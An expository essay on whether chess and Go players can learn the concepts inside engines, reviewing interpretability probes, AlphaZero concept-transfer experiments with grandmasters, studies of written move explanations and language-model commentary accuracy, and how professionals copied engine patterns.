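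In *Measuring intuition*, a discussion on a Go forum, John Fairbairn, who has written many books on Go but seldom plays, says he rarely learns anything new from a professional's commentary and finds most of it obvious. But when he covers the comments and studies the position himself, he feels bewildered. He picks out some feature that is "not exactly wrong" but isn't the one the professional chose to discuss. He tends to look for thickness (strong, solid stones), whereas professionals more often mention its opposite, thinness.

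Fairbairn knows what every word means, so a glossary wouldn't help him. He lacks a sense of which true statement matters most on a given board, and he doubts that anyone can learn this consciously. Another player on the forum compares it to a lecture that seems familiar until the student takes a quiz. A commentary could help by explaining why White's thinness outweighs Black's thickness in this position, and by showing a similar position where it doesn't. The professional may be unable to explain the ranking if it came to them at a glance, but they could still supply the similar position, because that only requires judging another board.

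## Whether people can learn the ideas inside an engine's judgement

A strong human player's judgement is hard to study because nobody can observe it directly. With an engine, researchers can record every number its network computes from a position, change one of them and see whether the engine's move changes. This lets them test how much of the engine's judgement consists of ideas people already have, and whether people can learn any of the rest.

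### Reading a concept from a network's numbers

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from earlier layers into new ones, and the last layers produce the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers at one layer to predict whether the position has some feature. A researcher multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and takes a total above some threshold to mean "yes".

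Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and a researcher wants to know whether it contains information about the bishop pair, which a player has if both their bishops are still on the board. Here are four invented positions.

| Position | First number | Second number | First minus second | Bishop pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | No |

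A cut-off on the difference between the two numbers separates the positions with the pair from those without it, but a cut-off on either number alone does not. The researcher then tests the formula on new positions. If it still works, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

Real layers have thousands of numbers, so a formula can fit a few positions by accident, and only its score on new positions counts. A probe can also succeed because the fact is easy to read from the board itself. Researchers check for this by trying the same kind of probe on the raw board and on an untrained network. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the network might not use it.

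### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess only from games against itself, so it can't have copied any concepts from people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in it. They fitted a probe for each concept, using up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games. Some concepts were simple, such as the bishop pair. Others were scores that Stockfish 8, an older engine, gives for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

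The probes recovered many of these concepts, at least in part. They mostly did badly on the raw board and the untrained network, but improved sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero had therefore developed something close to these concepts on its own.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to rebuild AlphaZero's value, its estimate of the result, from six of Stockfish's scores:

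value ≈ tanh(w1 × material + w2 × king safety + w3 × mobility + w4 × space + w5 × threats + w6 × imbalance)

The function tanh maps the total to a range from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. The total is the weighted sum from the argument about compressibility, with six named features instead of 20,000 unnamed ones. During training, material and space gained weight first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He also found that it learned the value of the pieces first and king safety later.

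The formula shows which concepts matter on average, but it can't explain why AlphaZero prefers one of two positions with the same six scores. The probes also gave an incomplete explanation. Their accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 layers, and for some concepts it fell. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers either choose moves or compute features that weren't on their list. They also searched those layers for patterns with an automatic method, but could not explain most of what it found.

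Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a clearer decline in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The network seems to turn features that people would name into ones they wouldn't. However, the deeper layers may still contain the human concepts in a more complicated form that these detection methods can miss.

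Some of an engine's preferences may have no reason behind them. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Many players today consider the two main replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. Which reply a network preferred was an accident of training, not a sign that the reply was better. This also matters for move 37, which had close rivals.

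### Dividing a judgement among the pieces

Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, tries to summarise an engine's judgement without using concepts. The method removes pieces from the board in many combinations, uses the engine to estimate White's chance of winning each time, and scores each piece by its average effect on that estimate. In one example, White has two rooks against Black's queen and the chances are even. Each rook scores +28 percentage points and the queen scores −56, so the three cancel out.

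The numbers add up exactly, but they don't show how much a piece's effect depends on the others. With only kings on the board, adding the rook on e4 raises White's chance from 50% to 98.3%. If White has the other rook and Black has no queen, the same rook adds less than two points because White is already winning. A learner who remembered that the rook was worth 28 points would be wrong in both cases. Spinnato shows that the results can still direct a player's attention, for example to a trapped rook that counts for much less than a free one, but picked the example positions by hand and didn't test whether players learn from them.

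### Whether the words of Go commentary match anything inside

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, asked whether the words that Go players use correspond to anything in a network. They collected 458,182 comments from about 9,500 games on the full-size board that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players. They fed the positions into two networks and used probes to predict whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term. One network had learned by imitating human games and played at about the level just below amateur dan. The other, ELF OpenGo, was much stronger and had learned from self-play.

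They tested each probe on pairs of positions, one whose comment contained the term and one whose comment didn't. The probe's score was the fraction of pairs in which it gave the higher total to the position with the term, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
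| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Row of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Require an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words, so the vocabulary corresponds to something in the networks. The comments are noisy, because reviewers leave out the obvious and mention things that never happened in the game. When Tomlin and colleagues used fixed rules to detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders on the board itself, the average scores rose from about 0.7 to above 0.95.

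More tellingly, a term that was easy to read from one network was almost always easy to read from the other, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two columns. The words therefore seem to describe what good and mediocre players have in common. If they described what makes a strong engine better than an amateur, they should have been much easier to read from the stronger network. The study covered only single words, so whole sentences might do better. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) has since introduced a test of Go vocabulary for language models, prompted by earlier reports of models that recommended good moves but explained them wrongly.

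### Reading ahead without search

Part of what looks like intuition in a network is calculation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a White rook gives checkmate on h4. The network has a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers could test whether the numbers contained information about h4 before anyone had moved.

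A probe could predict the square of White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. To find out whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for that one square with numbers from a slightly altered position. In one of the later layers, this reduced the odds of the right move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Interfering with the unrelated square that had the largest effect would have lowered it only to about 37%.

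Look-ahead was most likely to be found in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela could solve and a weaker version couldn't. They followed a single line of play, didn't test whether the network compares several, and don't have a full account of how it looks ahead. A win three moves deep is easy to show as a variation, but it is very different from a judgement about the next 50 to 100 moves.

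Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can find the winning move and then play a different one. They converted the numbers at each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had ended there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final layer didn't. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and 68% of the time the network replaced them with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's tendency towards safe play, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

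The true explanation for the network's choice of the quiet move in such a puzzle is that safe moves are usually better. This is a rule of thumb, much like the ones Watson and Hendriks complained about, and here it gives the wrong move.

### Looking for ideas that people don't have

Most of this work looks inside engines for things that people already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They worked with chess, but they name move 37, from Go, as a leading example of such knowledge.

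The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was only 75 rating points ahead, which would give it about 61% of the points in a match, so the disagreements should involve things AlphaZero learned late. For each position, they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it rated lower. They looked for a set of weights, like those of a probe, that gave a higher total at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the others. For a plan that works by avoiding something, they reversed the condition. Of the sets that met the condition, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero and keeps the concept simple.

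A set of weights found this way might fit only one position or express something every player already knows, so Schut and colleagues put each candidate through two filters.

To test whether the candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a pupil. They picked one that chose the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained the pupil on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

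For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from human grandmasters' games. They then tested which set's patterns of numbers inside the network could better reproduce the concept's weights. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games did consistently better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

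People might still be able to learn the other 983. Some were probably familiar already, and others may have applied to only one position. But the remaining sample is biased towards ideas that can be taught, because the researchers had already discarded any that another network couldn't learn from examples.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, with four positions per concept, and chose a move in every position. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuation from its search. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the positions between the first and last rounds, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

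World-class players are busy, so each had only a fixed amount of time to study the solutions. Schut and colleagues think the players might have learned more without that limit.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
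| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15. Either way, the player got one more answer right, so the overall result depends mainly on the other three players.

All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the scores imply a net gain of 11 positions, and whole-number changes that fit this total and the published counts can't give a standard error below about 0.32. The average gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors from zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

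It is less clear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen positions in which the natural move was wrong, a grandmaster might start looking for unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for hidden ideas routinely and so are harder to influence. The first grandmaster's score casts doubt on that argument, since a player who already searched for such moves should have found at least one in twelve.

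A better reason for doubt is that, in the experiment with networks, pupil networks that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games also improved at the concept positions, though by less. Grandmasters might well do the same, but no group of players studied unrelated positions, and none took both tests without studying. Part of the 22-point gain could therefore come from practice with the format or general exposure to AlphaZero's style.

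A comparison group would settle this, but it would have to be large. If players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions scored 35% and those who studied the right concepts scored 47%, by a standard calculation each group would need to answer about 260 test positions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 positions per player, that is about 22 players per group, or 44 in total. There are too few world champions for a study of that size, so ordinary grandmasters would be more practical.

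### Examples in place of definitions

The grandmasters saw only the positions, AlphaZero's moves and its lines, with no name or definition for any concept.

In that position, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, as most players would. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop goes back to e3. This detour helps White a few moves later, although it seems only to give Black a free pawn move. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost after the same trade.

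A player could state this explanation in one sentence, and it passes a strict test, because moving one pawn reverses the verdict. The case for explaining a judgement with words and variations therefore holds for this move.

The concept behind it is much harder to state. AlphaZero's weights also link it to a position where White quietly moves the queen to d2, planning to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king many moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving piece placement. That description would fit many good chess moves, and some bad ones too. They admit that the link between the two positions isn't obvious and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from none of four correct to two of four.

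Two more correct answers are weak evidence, but they agree with the overall result. The examples seem to have taught the players something that the researchers couldn't state usefully, even with the exact weights. That supports Wu's view that professionals learn such judgements mostly from working with engines.

Each player had only four examples of each concept and limited time to study them, which counts against the stronger claim that these judgements are too complicated to pass on except through years of practice. If the players learned the concept, it must have been fairly simple for someone who already knew that much chess. It might still be very complicated for a beginner, who would have to learn everything the grandmaster already knew.

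The examples also came with variations, so the players could follow AlphaZero's line and see what the strange move was for, rather than learning only from verdicts such as "this move loses two points". They couldn't enter their own move and see how AlphaZero would answer it, and Schut and colleagues suggest adding this. An amateur using an engine at home can already test moves this way.

On this evidence, people can probably learn part of a judgement that no human had before, even without a definition. The experiment can't show whether words would help, because every player studied without them. Finding out would take a second group with the same positions, lines and study time, plus a strong player's written comments.

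## What written explanations add for players and for language models

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts without written comments. Experiments with written explanations have mostly used weaker players and simpler positions. Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of human pupils, which lets them measure how much of an engine's evaluation a written explanation conveys.

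### Novices who explained moves to themselves

In *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding* (2007), de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt compared three ways for novices to study a chess endgame. One group explained the moves to themselves, another predicted the moves, and a third just watched. In the test that followed, the group that had explained the moves checkmated the black king more often than the other two, and the group that had predicted them did no better than the group that had watched.

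The benefit lasted at least until the test, when the novices had to find the moves themselves. But they had come up with the explanations themselves rather than reading them. A beginner who thinks "the rook keeps the king on this side of the board" can check the idea against the next few moves and drop it if it fails, while someone who reads an expert's comment can accept it without checking. The experiment is therefore good evidence that looking for reasons helps, but much weaker evidence that reading an expert's reasons helps.

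An endgame also has a clear goal and a few principles that usually apply, and the novices discovered these. There are no such principles for a fifth-line shoulder hit in Go.

### Reasons taken from an engine's formula

In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) gave chess players computer-written reasons for recommended moves. They used a version of Stockfish that scored positions with a hand-designed formula, a sum of more than 100 named items such as mobility and danger to the king. Their program picked out the largest items, turned each into a sentence, and displayed the sentences next to the engine's recommended move. Players could choose whether to follow the recommendation.

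The items have different scales, so the program first compared each with its usual size in a sample of 120 random positions:

scaled score = (score in this position − average score) / typical variation

Suppose a pawn that can advance safely scores 90, against an average of 30 and a typical variation of 20. Its scaled score is 3. If mobility scores 60, against an average of 40 and the same variation, its scaled score is 1, so the program would mention the pawn first.

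The published procedure ranks the items by size without subtracting what they would score after a different move. As a result, a pawn that can advance whatever White plays could appear as the reason for almost any move.

Das and Chernova tested the program over several days on endgames with at most 12 pieces, comparing it with two versions of the display that gave no reasons. They measured how often players won and how their moves ranked among the available ones. They report that players improved, and that the improvement was visible after the reasons were removed.

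The version that did significantly better than both comparison displays included knowledge added by a human expert. For example, Stockfish's formula had no term for checkmate, so the program couldn't give "this leads to checkmate" as a reason without the expert's additions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from pointing out a concrete goal rather than from explaining a positional judgement.

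Stockfish's developers have since replaced the formula with a neural network, which has no named items to pick from. Other researchers have tried to explain moves without words. *Explain Your Move* (2019) describes a method that highlights the parts of the board relevant to a move and can draw a separate map for each of an engine's top three choices. These maps show players where to look, but players still have to work out how the highlighted pieces relate to the move.

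### What an engine's printout leaves out

Language models write fluently about chess but mostly play it badly, so developers connect them to engines, which usually send their results as text. S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) built two versions of the same system to measure what is lost by using text, in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*.

In both versions, the language model could query Leela about any position and receive a short text listing the best moves, the probability of each and an estimate of who stood better. One version also received Leela's internal signals, 1,024 numbers from the second-to-last layer of its network. A small translating network turned these into 32 extra inputs that the language model could process alongside words. Both versions had the same training examples and rewards.

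| Task | Text only | Text and internal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the move of a human with a given rating | 45% | 53% |
| Do the same for grandmasters, players short of time and mismatched opponents | 39% | 49% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by how interesting players found them (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move (overlap with a human's wording, out of 100) | 33.2 | 45.8 |
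| Comment on a whole game (grade from 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The text version did worse on every task. The paper's more detailed results give 57%, 0.67 and 50.3 for three of the figures on the right, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The grades for whole-game commentary need particular caution because another language model assigned them. The same kind of grade was also the reward in training, so both versions may have learned partly to write what earns high grades.

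The gap was largest for interesting puzzles. A player might enjoy a puzzle because the solution is surprising or elegant, which is hard to tell from a list of best moves. Making the language model larger didn't solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter version with only the text reached 0.08, while a 4-billion-parameter version with access to the signals reached 0.38.

The text version also made poorer use of the engine. Whatever the task, it adopted Leela's top recommendation in 62–76% of cases, even when the task was to predict a human's mistake. When the version with internal signals wrote commentary, it most often tried a different move, ran Leela on the result and compared the two positions. Learners do much the same when they enter a reply to see how an engine responds.

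In commentary on whole games, the text version gave most space to moves that changed the evaluation. It discussed shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns that human commentators ignore, and skipped sacrifices and quiet winning moves that barely changed the evaluation. A strong move often leaves the evaluation unchanged because the engine's earlier evaluation already assumed it would be played.

S I and colleagues checked that the signals themselves made the difference. When they replaced 8 of the 32 extra inputs with inputs from unrelated positions, the correlation for interesting puzzles fell from 0.52 to 0.38. When they removed the text and kept the signals, the results hardly changed. A smaller test in Go showed a similar gap. The system predicted 48% of mid-level amateurs' moves and 50% of strong amateurs' moves with signals from KataGo, compared with 36% and 39% from text.

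They call the gap "verbalization debt" and conclude that text is a structural bottleneck. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the text was a summary of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words). A longer text could have included the probability of every legal move, which they think is part of what makes a puzzle interesting. The experiment shows how much this particular printout leaves out. The printout is close to what an amateur sees on an engine's screen at home, which helps explain why Wu and others find it hard to learn reasons from such feedback.

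The better version's commentary was also in words. If it conveyed more of Leela's judgement to a human reader, then the poor printout was a bigger obstacle than language itself.

### Twelve players who read the commentary

S I and colleagues tested this with twelve university chess club members, all rated at least 1700, who read comments by both versions on 15 positions. The players preferred the version with internal signals in 72% of cases. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.2 for insight, against 2.5 for the text version, and 4.3 for accuracy, against 3.2. One player wrote that the text version's comment was correct that White was better but didn't explain why.

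The players also estimated who stood better in each position after reading a comment on it, and the researchers compared their estimates with Stockfish's. In simple positions, the two versions' comments were about equally helpful, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.79. In complex positions, the correlation was 0.69 after reading the better commentary, 0.28 after the text version's, and 0.15 with no commentary.

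This is the most direct evidence so far that a written comment can improve a player's judgement of a difficult position, but it is weak. Each correlation is based on only five positions, and for a single player it would normally have to reach about 0.88 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averaging over twelve players reduces the effect of chance, but they all judged the same five positions. They also read comments by several systems on each position, so an earlier comment could have affected a later estimate.

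A player could also have copied the answer from the commentary. If a comment says that White is winning despite being a pawn down, the reader can mark "White is winning" without understanding the position. The paired-position test avoids this because its questions are about boards that the commentary never mentions. A simpler improvement would be to delete every statement about who is better and see whether the remaining reasons help.

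### How many statements in a commentary are false

Readers can learn the wrong reasons for a move from a partly false comment, and the errors are hard to notice when the comment is fluent. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), Hebbar, Oh and colleagues checked language models' commentary one claim at a time, using 325 position-move pairs from a classic textbook, recent tournament games and positions where people often go wrong.

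The method first has a language model split a comment into small claims. The model must then check each claim with chess software, which can list the squares a piece attacks, play out a variation or get an evaluation from Stockfish. One comment said that a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter along the e-file. The queen was in the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file, so two of the three claims were false.

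For 125 of the positions, the researchers also took the main ideas from a human expert's annotation and counted how many of them the comment mentioned. They had the leading models write comments both with and without access to the chess software.

| Model | False claims, no software | False claims, with software | Expert ideas covered, no software | Expert ideas covered, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
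| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Gemini's coverage fell because it used up its allowance of software queries and wrote nothing for 25 positions. For the rest, it covered 60.3% of the ideas. These models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may make fewer mistakes.

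Without software, GPT-5.4 identified bad moves about as well as chance. Of the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only 5 of them were bad, and picking 39 at random would have caught about six. With software, it caught all 41, presumably by reading the verdict from Stockfish. This helps a reader who wants a correct comment, but it doesn't mean the model had learned to judge chess positions.

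The true share of false claims is probably higher for some models than the table shows. Four strong amateurs checked a sample of 50 claims. Each agreed with the method on at least 83% of the claims it had marked false, but on only 14% to 57% of those it had marked true, though just 15 claims in the sample were marked true.

An older method, asking a language model to grade the whole comment, is much less useful. Hebbar and colleagues applied it to 1,948 comments, 451 of which had at least half their claims wrong. For GPT-5.4 without software, the grader gave high relevance marks to 96.9% of the mostly false comments and 96.9% of all comments, so its marks did not help tell false comments from true ones.

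### A comment that misses the point

A comment can also avoid obvious errors and still fail to explain the move. In one position that Hebbar and colleagues describe, Black gives check with the queen on h4 and White's king has to go to g1. Black then captures a bishop on g2 with a rook, giving check again. The rook had stood between the two queens, so moving it lets Black's queen attack White's. White has to deal with the check, and Black then takes White's queen.

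One model explained this. Another wrote that the check on h4 was the strongest move, that Black's queen and rook would become very active, and that Black would keep a huge attack against the exposed king. The second model confidently praised the right move but never mentioned the capture on g2, so a reader would not have learned why the check wins.

Hebbar and colleagues are generous in calling that comment's individual claims defensible. One claim is that Black threatens a further queen check on h2, but White's king on g1 could take the queen there because no black piece protects it. Under their rules, a claimed threat counts as true if the move is legal, even if it gains nothing. This avoids arguments over loosely worded comments, but it also means that some bad advice is counted as true.

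Coverage of expert ideas was low partly because of how the researchers counted. They took the ideas for each position from one source and gave no credit to a comment that developed a different sound plan. Still, the best comment on each position from any model covered 83.1% of the ideas on average. Between them, the models could therefore make most of the experts' points, but no single model reliably picked out the ones that mattered. Fairbairn had the same difficulty with Go positions.

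### Strong moves with weak explanations

If bad explanations came mainly from bad play, a stronger player should explain better. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, a small language model that uses the internal signals of a Leela network and plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster. GPT-5.6-Sol graded explanations from QUEEN and four other systems on a scale of 1 to 5.

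| System | Estimated rating | Use of chess concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | Lost all 32 games | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The quality of the systems' writing was a poor guide to which one to learn moves from. C1-4B lost every game but scored 4.94 for fluency. QUEEN, by far the strongest player, scored lowest for fluency and second lowest for its use of concepts such as pins, forks and outposts (well-protected advanced squares).

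The grades are not entirely trustworthy because GPT-5.6-Sol graded its own explanations along with the others, and it gave itself the top score for concepts. For the choice of which variations to discuss, it gave itself and QUEEN 3.51 and Gemini a slightly higher score. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that QUEEN's explanations are about as coherent as those of the leading models. That conclusion fits QUEEN's score for variations much better than its score for concepts.

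QUEEN's training probably explains the difference. For each position, QUEEN suggested three moves and explained the positions that followed. Another language model combined these into an explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to throw out explanations whose main line was worse than the one QUEEN had given before, and QUEEN then trained on the rest. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

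Stockfish could detect bad moves in this process, but nothing checked whether the explanations used chess terms correctly. If QUEEN described a harmless bishop move as a pin, the error could pass into the combined explanation and then into the next round of training. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect this is why the concept score stayed low.

QUEEN first learned from explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. In another version, the researchers instead used sentences that a program had filled in from Stockfish's old formula, much as Das and Chernova did. After the same number of rounds, this version was stronger, at 2497 against 2346, so formulaic explanations were good enough to start from if the aim was better moves.

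### Better choices now, better play later, or only more confidence

These experiments measure different things, and a written explanation can succeed at one of them without the others.

| Study | With the explanation available | Later, without it | Players' own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Bruin and colleagues, self-explanation | – | More checkmates | – |
| Das and Chernova | – | Better endgame play | Felt they understood more |
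| S I and colleagues | Better estimates of complex positions | Not tested | Found the comments more insightful |

Someone who always has a commentary available may only need it to make better choices now, in which case it hardly matters whether they copy its verdict or follow its reasons. Das and Chernova's players could also see the engine's recommended move and could have played well by following it, so only their results without help are evidence of learning.

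The evidence that written explanations improve later play comes from two studies of endgames, and neither covers judging quiet middlegame positions. Commercial coaching programs now write explanations of a player's own games, but there is little evidence on whether these improve later play. According to AI Central's *Experience Beats Analysis*, a reviewer who used one such program, DecodeChess, for three months found that its explanations didn't build on each other, because it keeps no record of what the player already understands. The article also mentions a randomised experiment at the University of British Columbia in which lessons built from players' own mistakes worked better than general ones. That supports choosing material to suit the learner, but it doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the exercises.

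Another company in the article reports that students gained nearly 900 rating points in under a year. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that gain came from the teaching, because practice alone can matter a lot. De Bruin's doctoral thesis studied young players selected for the Dutch national training programme and found that differences in serious play and private study accounted for about 71% of the variation in their ratings. De Bruin counted reading chess books as private study, so some of that practice also involved written explanations.

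Explanations easily make players more confident, and that confidence is easily mistaken for learning. Das and Chernova's players felt that they understood more when the display gave reasons, with or without the expert's additions. De Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt compared how well novices and experienced players could judge their own understanding of an endgame in *Improving metacomprehension accuracy and self-regulation* (2007). The novices' accuracy was close to zero, so their feeling of having understood barely predicted how well they would play.

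The experienced players judged themselves more accurately and improved at the endgame. A dan player's report that a comment on move 37 makes sense is therefore probably better evidence than a beginner's, though both players would still have to try another position.

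## How long it takes to understand an engine's move, and at what playing strength

When people say they understand an engine's move, they may mean that they accept it as good, can copy it, can handle the opponent's replies to it, or can judge when it applies. These take very different amounts of time. The table shows what each means for AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line.

| Achievement | What the player can do | How to check |
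|---|---|---|
| Accepting the move | Believe that it was good in Lee's game | Ask the player |
| Copying it | Play it again when the nearby stones look the same | Look through the player's games |
| Handling the replies | Answer any sensible reply without losing ground | Have an engine try different replies |
| Judging when it applies | Tell boards where it is good from boards where it is bad | Use paired positions |

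Accepting that an engine's move is good takes less time than understanding it. Admiration for AlphaGo's move 37 spread within a day, and anyone who runs KataGo today can see its rating of the move in seconds. The long time Lee Sedol took to reply is not a measure of how quickly people accept a move, because he had to find an answer to it.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026, thinks that players below dan level are now far too ready to accept a move as right if KataGo agrees. By contrast, he recalls that the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, sometimes called a KataGo recommendation an error in commentaries on his own games and preferred another move. People who understand a move less may therefore accept it faster.

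### How fast professionals copied new patterns

Copying is easiest to measure in the corners, where players often follow joseki. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought. They compared the years before and after February 2017, when Leela, the first strong Go engine that anyone could use, came out (a chess engine has the same name).

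The pattern that became the most popular after 2017 soon rose from about 0% of play to 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been 8–13% for about 15 years, then jumped to as much as 37%.

Choi and colleagues also give a measure of concentration that economists use for markets. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns:

chance that two random games have the same pattern = s1² + s2² + s3² + …

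The chance that two games picked at random shared a corner pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

The figures are yearly, so they can't show how many weeks a professional needed. Most players could memorise eight moves in an evening. Deciding to trust them in a tournament probably took longer, and professionals as a group did that within a few years.

### Why the best players copied more

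The strongest 10% of professionals adopted the new patterns more than the weakest 10% did. The table shows the combined share of the ten patterns that were most common in 2021.

| | Top tenth of professionals | Bottom tenth of professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Share in 2003 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Share in 2021 | 66.8% | 52.6% |
| Increase in percentage points | 62.8 | 50.1 |

Choi and colleagues attribute this to what economists call absorptive capacity, the knowledge someone needs before they can use new knowledge. An engine's output doesn't include the reasons a pattern is good, so they think a player needs great skill to understand the pattern and know how to play on. They also suggest that the best players had the most to gain, since no person was strong enough to teach them.

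But the game records only show which moves people played. A professional who spent more hours memorising would produce the same figures without understanding the patterns any better.

The gap is also fairly small. In percentage points, the weakest tenth increased their use of these patterns by about four-fifths as much as the strongest tenth, and their use grew by a larger multiple. Part of the gap may come from opponents, because both players' moves form the pattern. If each player independently kept to the common patterns with the same probability, that probability would be 82% in the top group and 73% in the bottom group, since 0.82² is about 67% and 0.73² about 53%. Choi and colleagues grouped the games by the player who started the pattern, though they also ran a check on the opponent's strength.

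Several facts fit the idea that top players simply prepare more. After 2017, professionals spent less of their clock time on standard patterns and more on later parts of the game, as they would if they had learned the patterns at home. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, says that Shin Jin-seo spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5% of his moves match the engine's suggestion, against an average of 28.5%. This evidence comes from only one player, though he is the best.

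Age and memory could matter too. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* that young professionals' moves improved more than older professionals' after engines became public, and the top tenth probably contains more young players. A commenter on a computer-chess forum suggests that top players may also remember more opening moves from the same hours of study.

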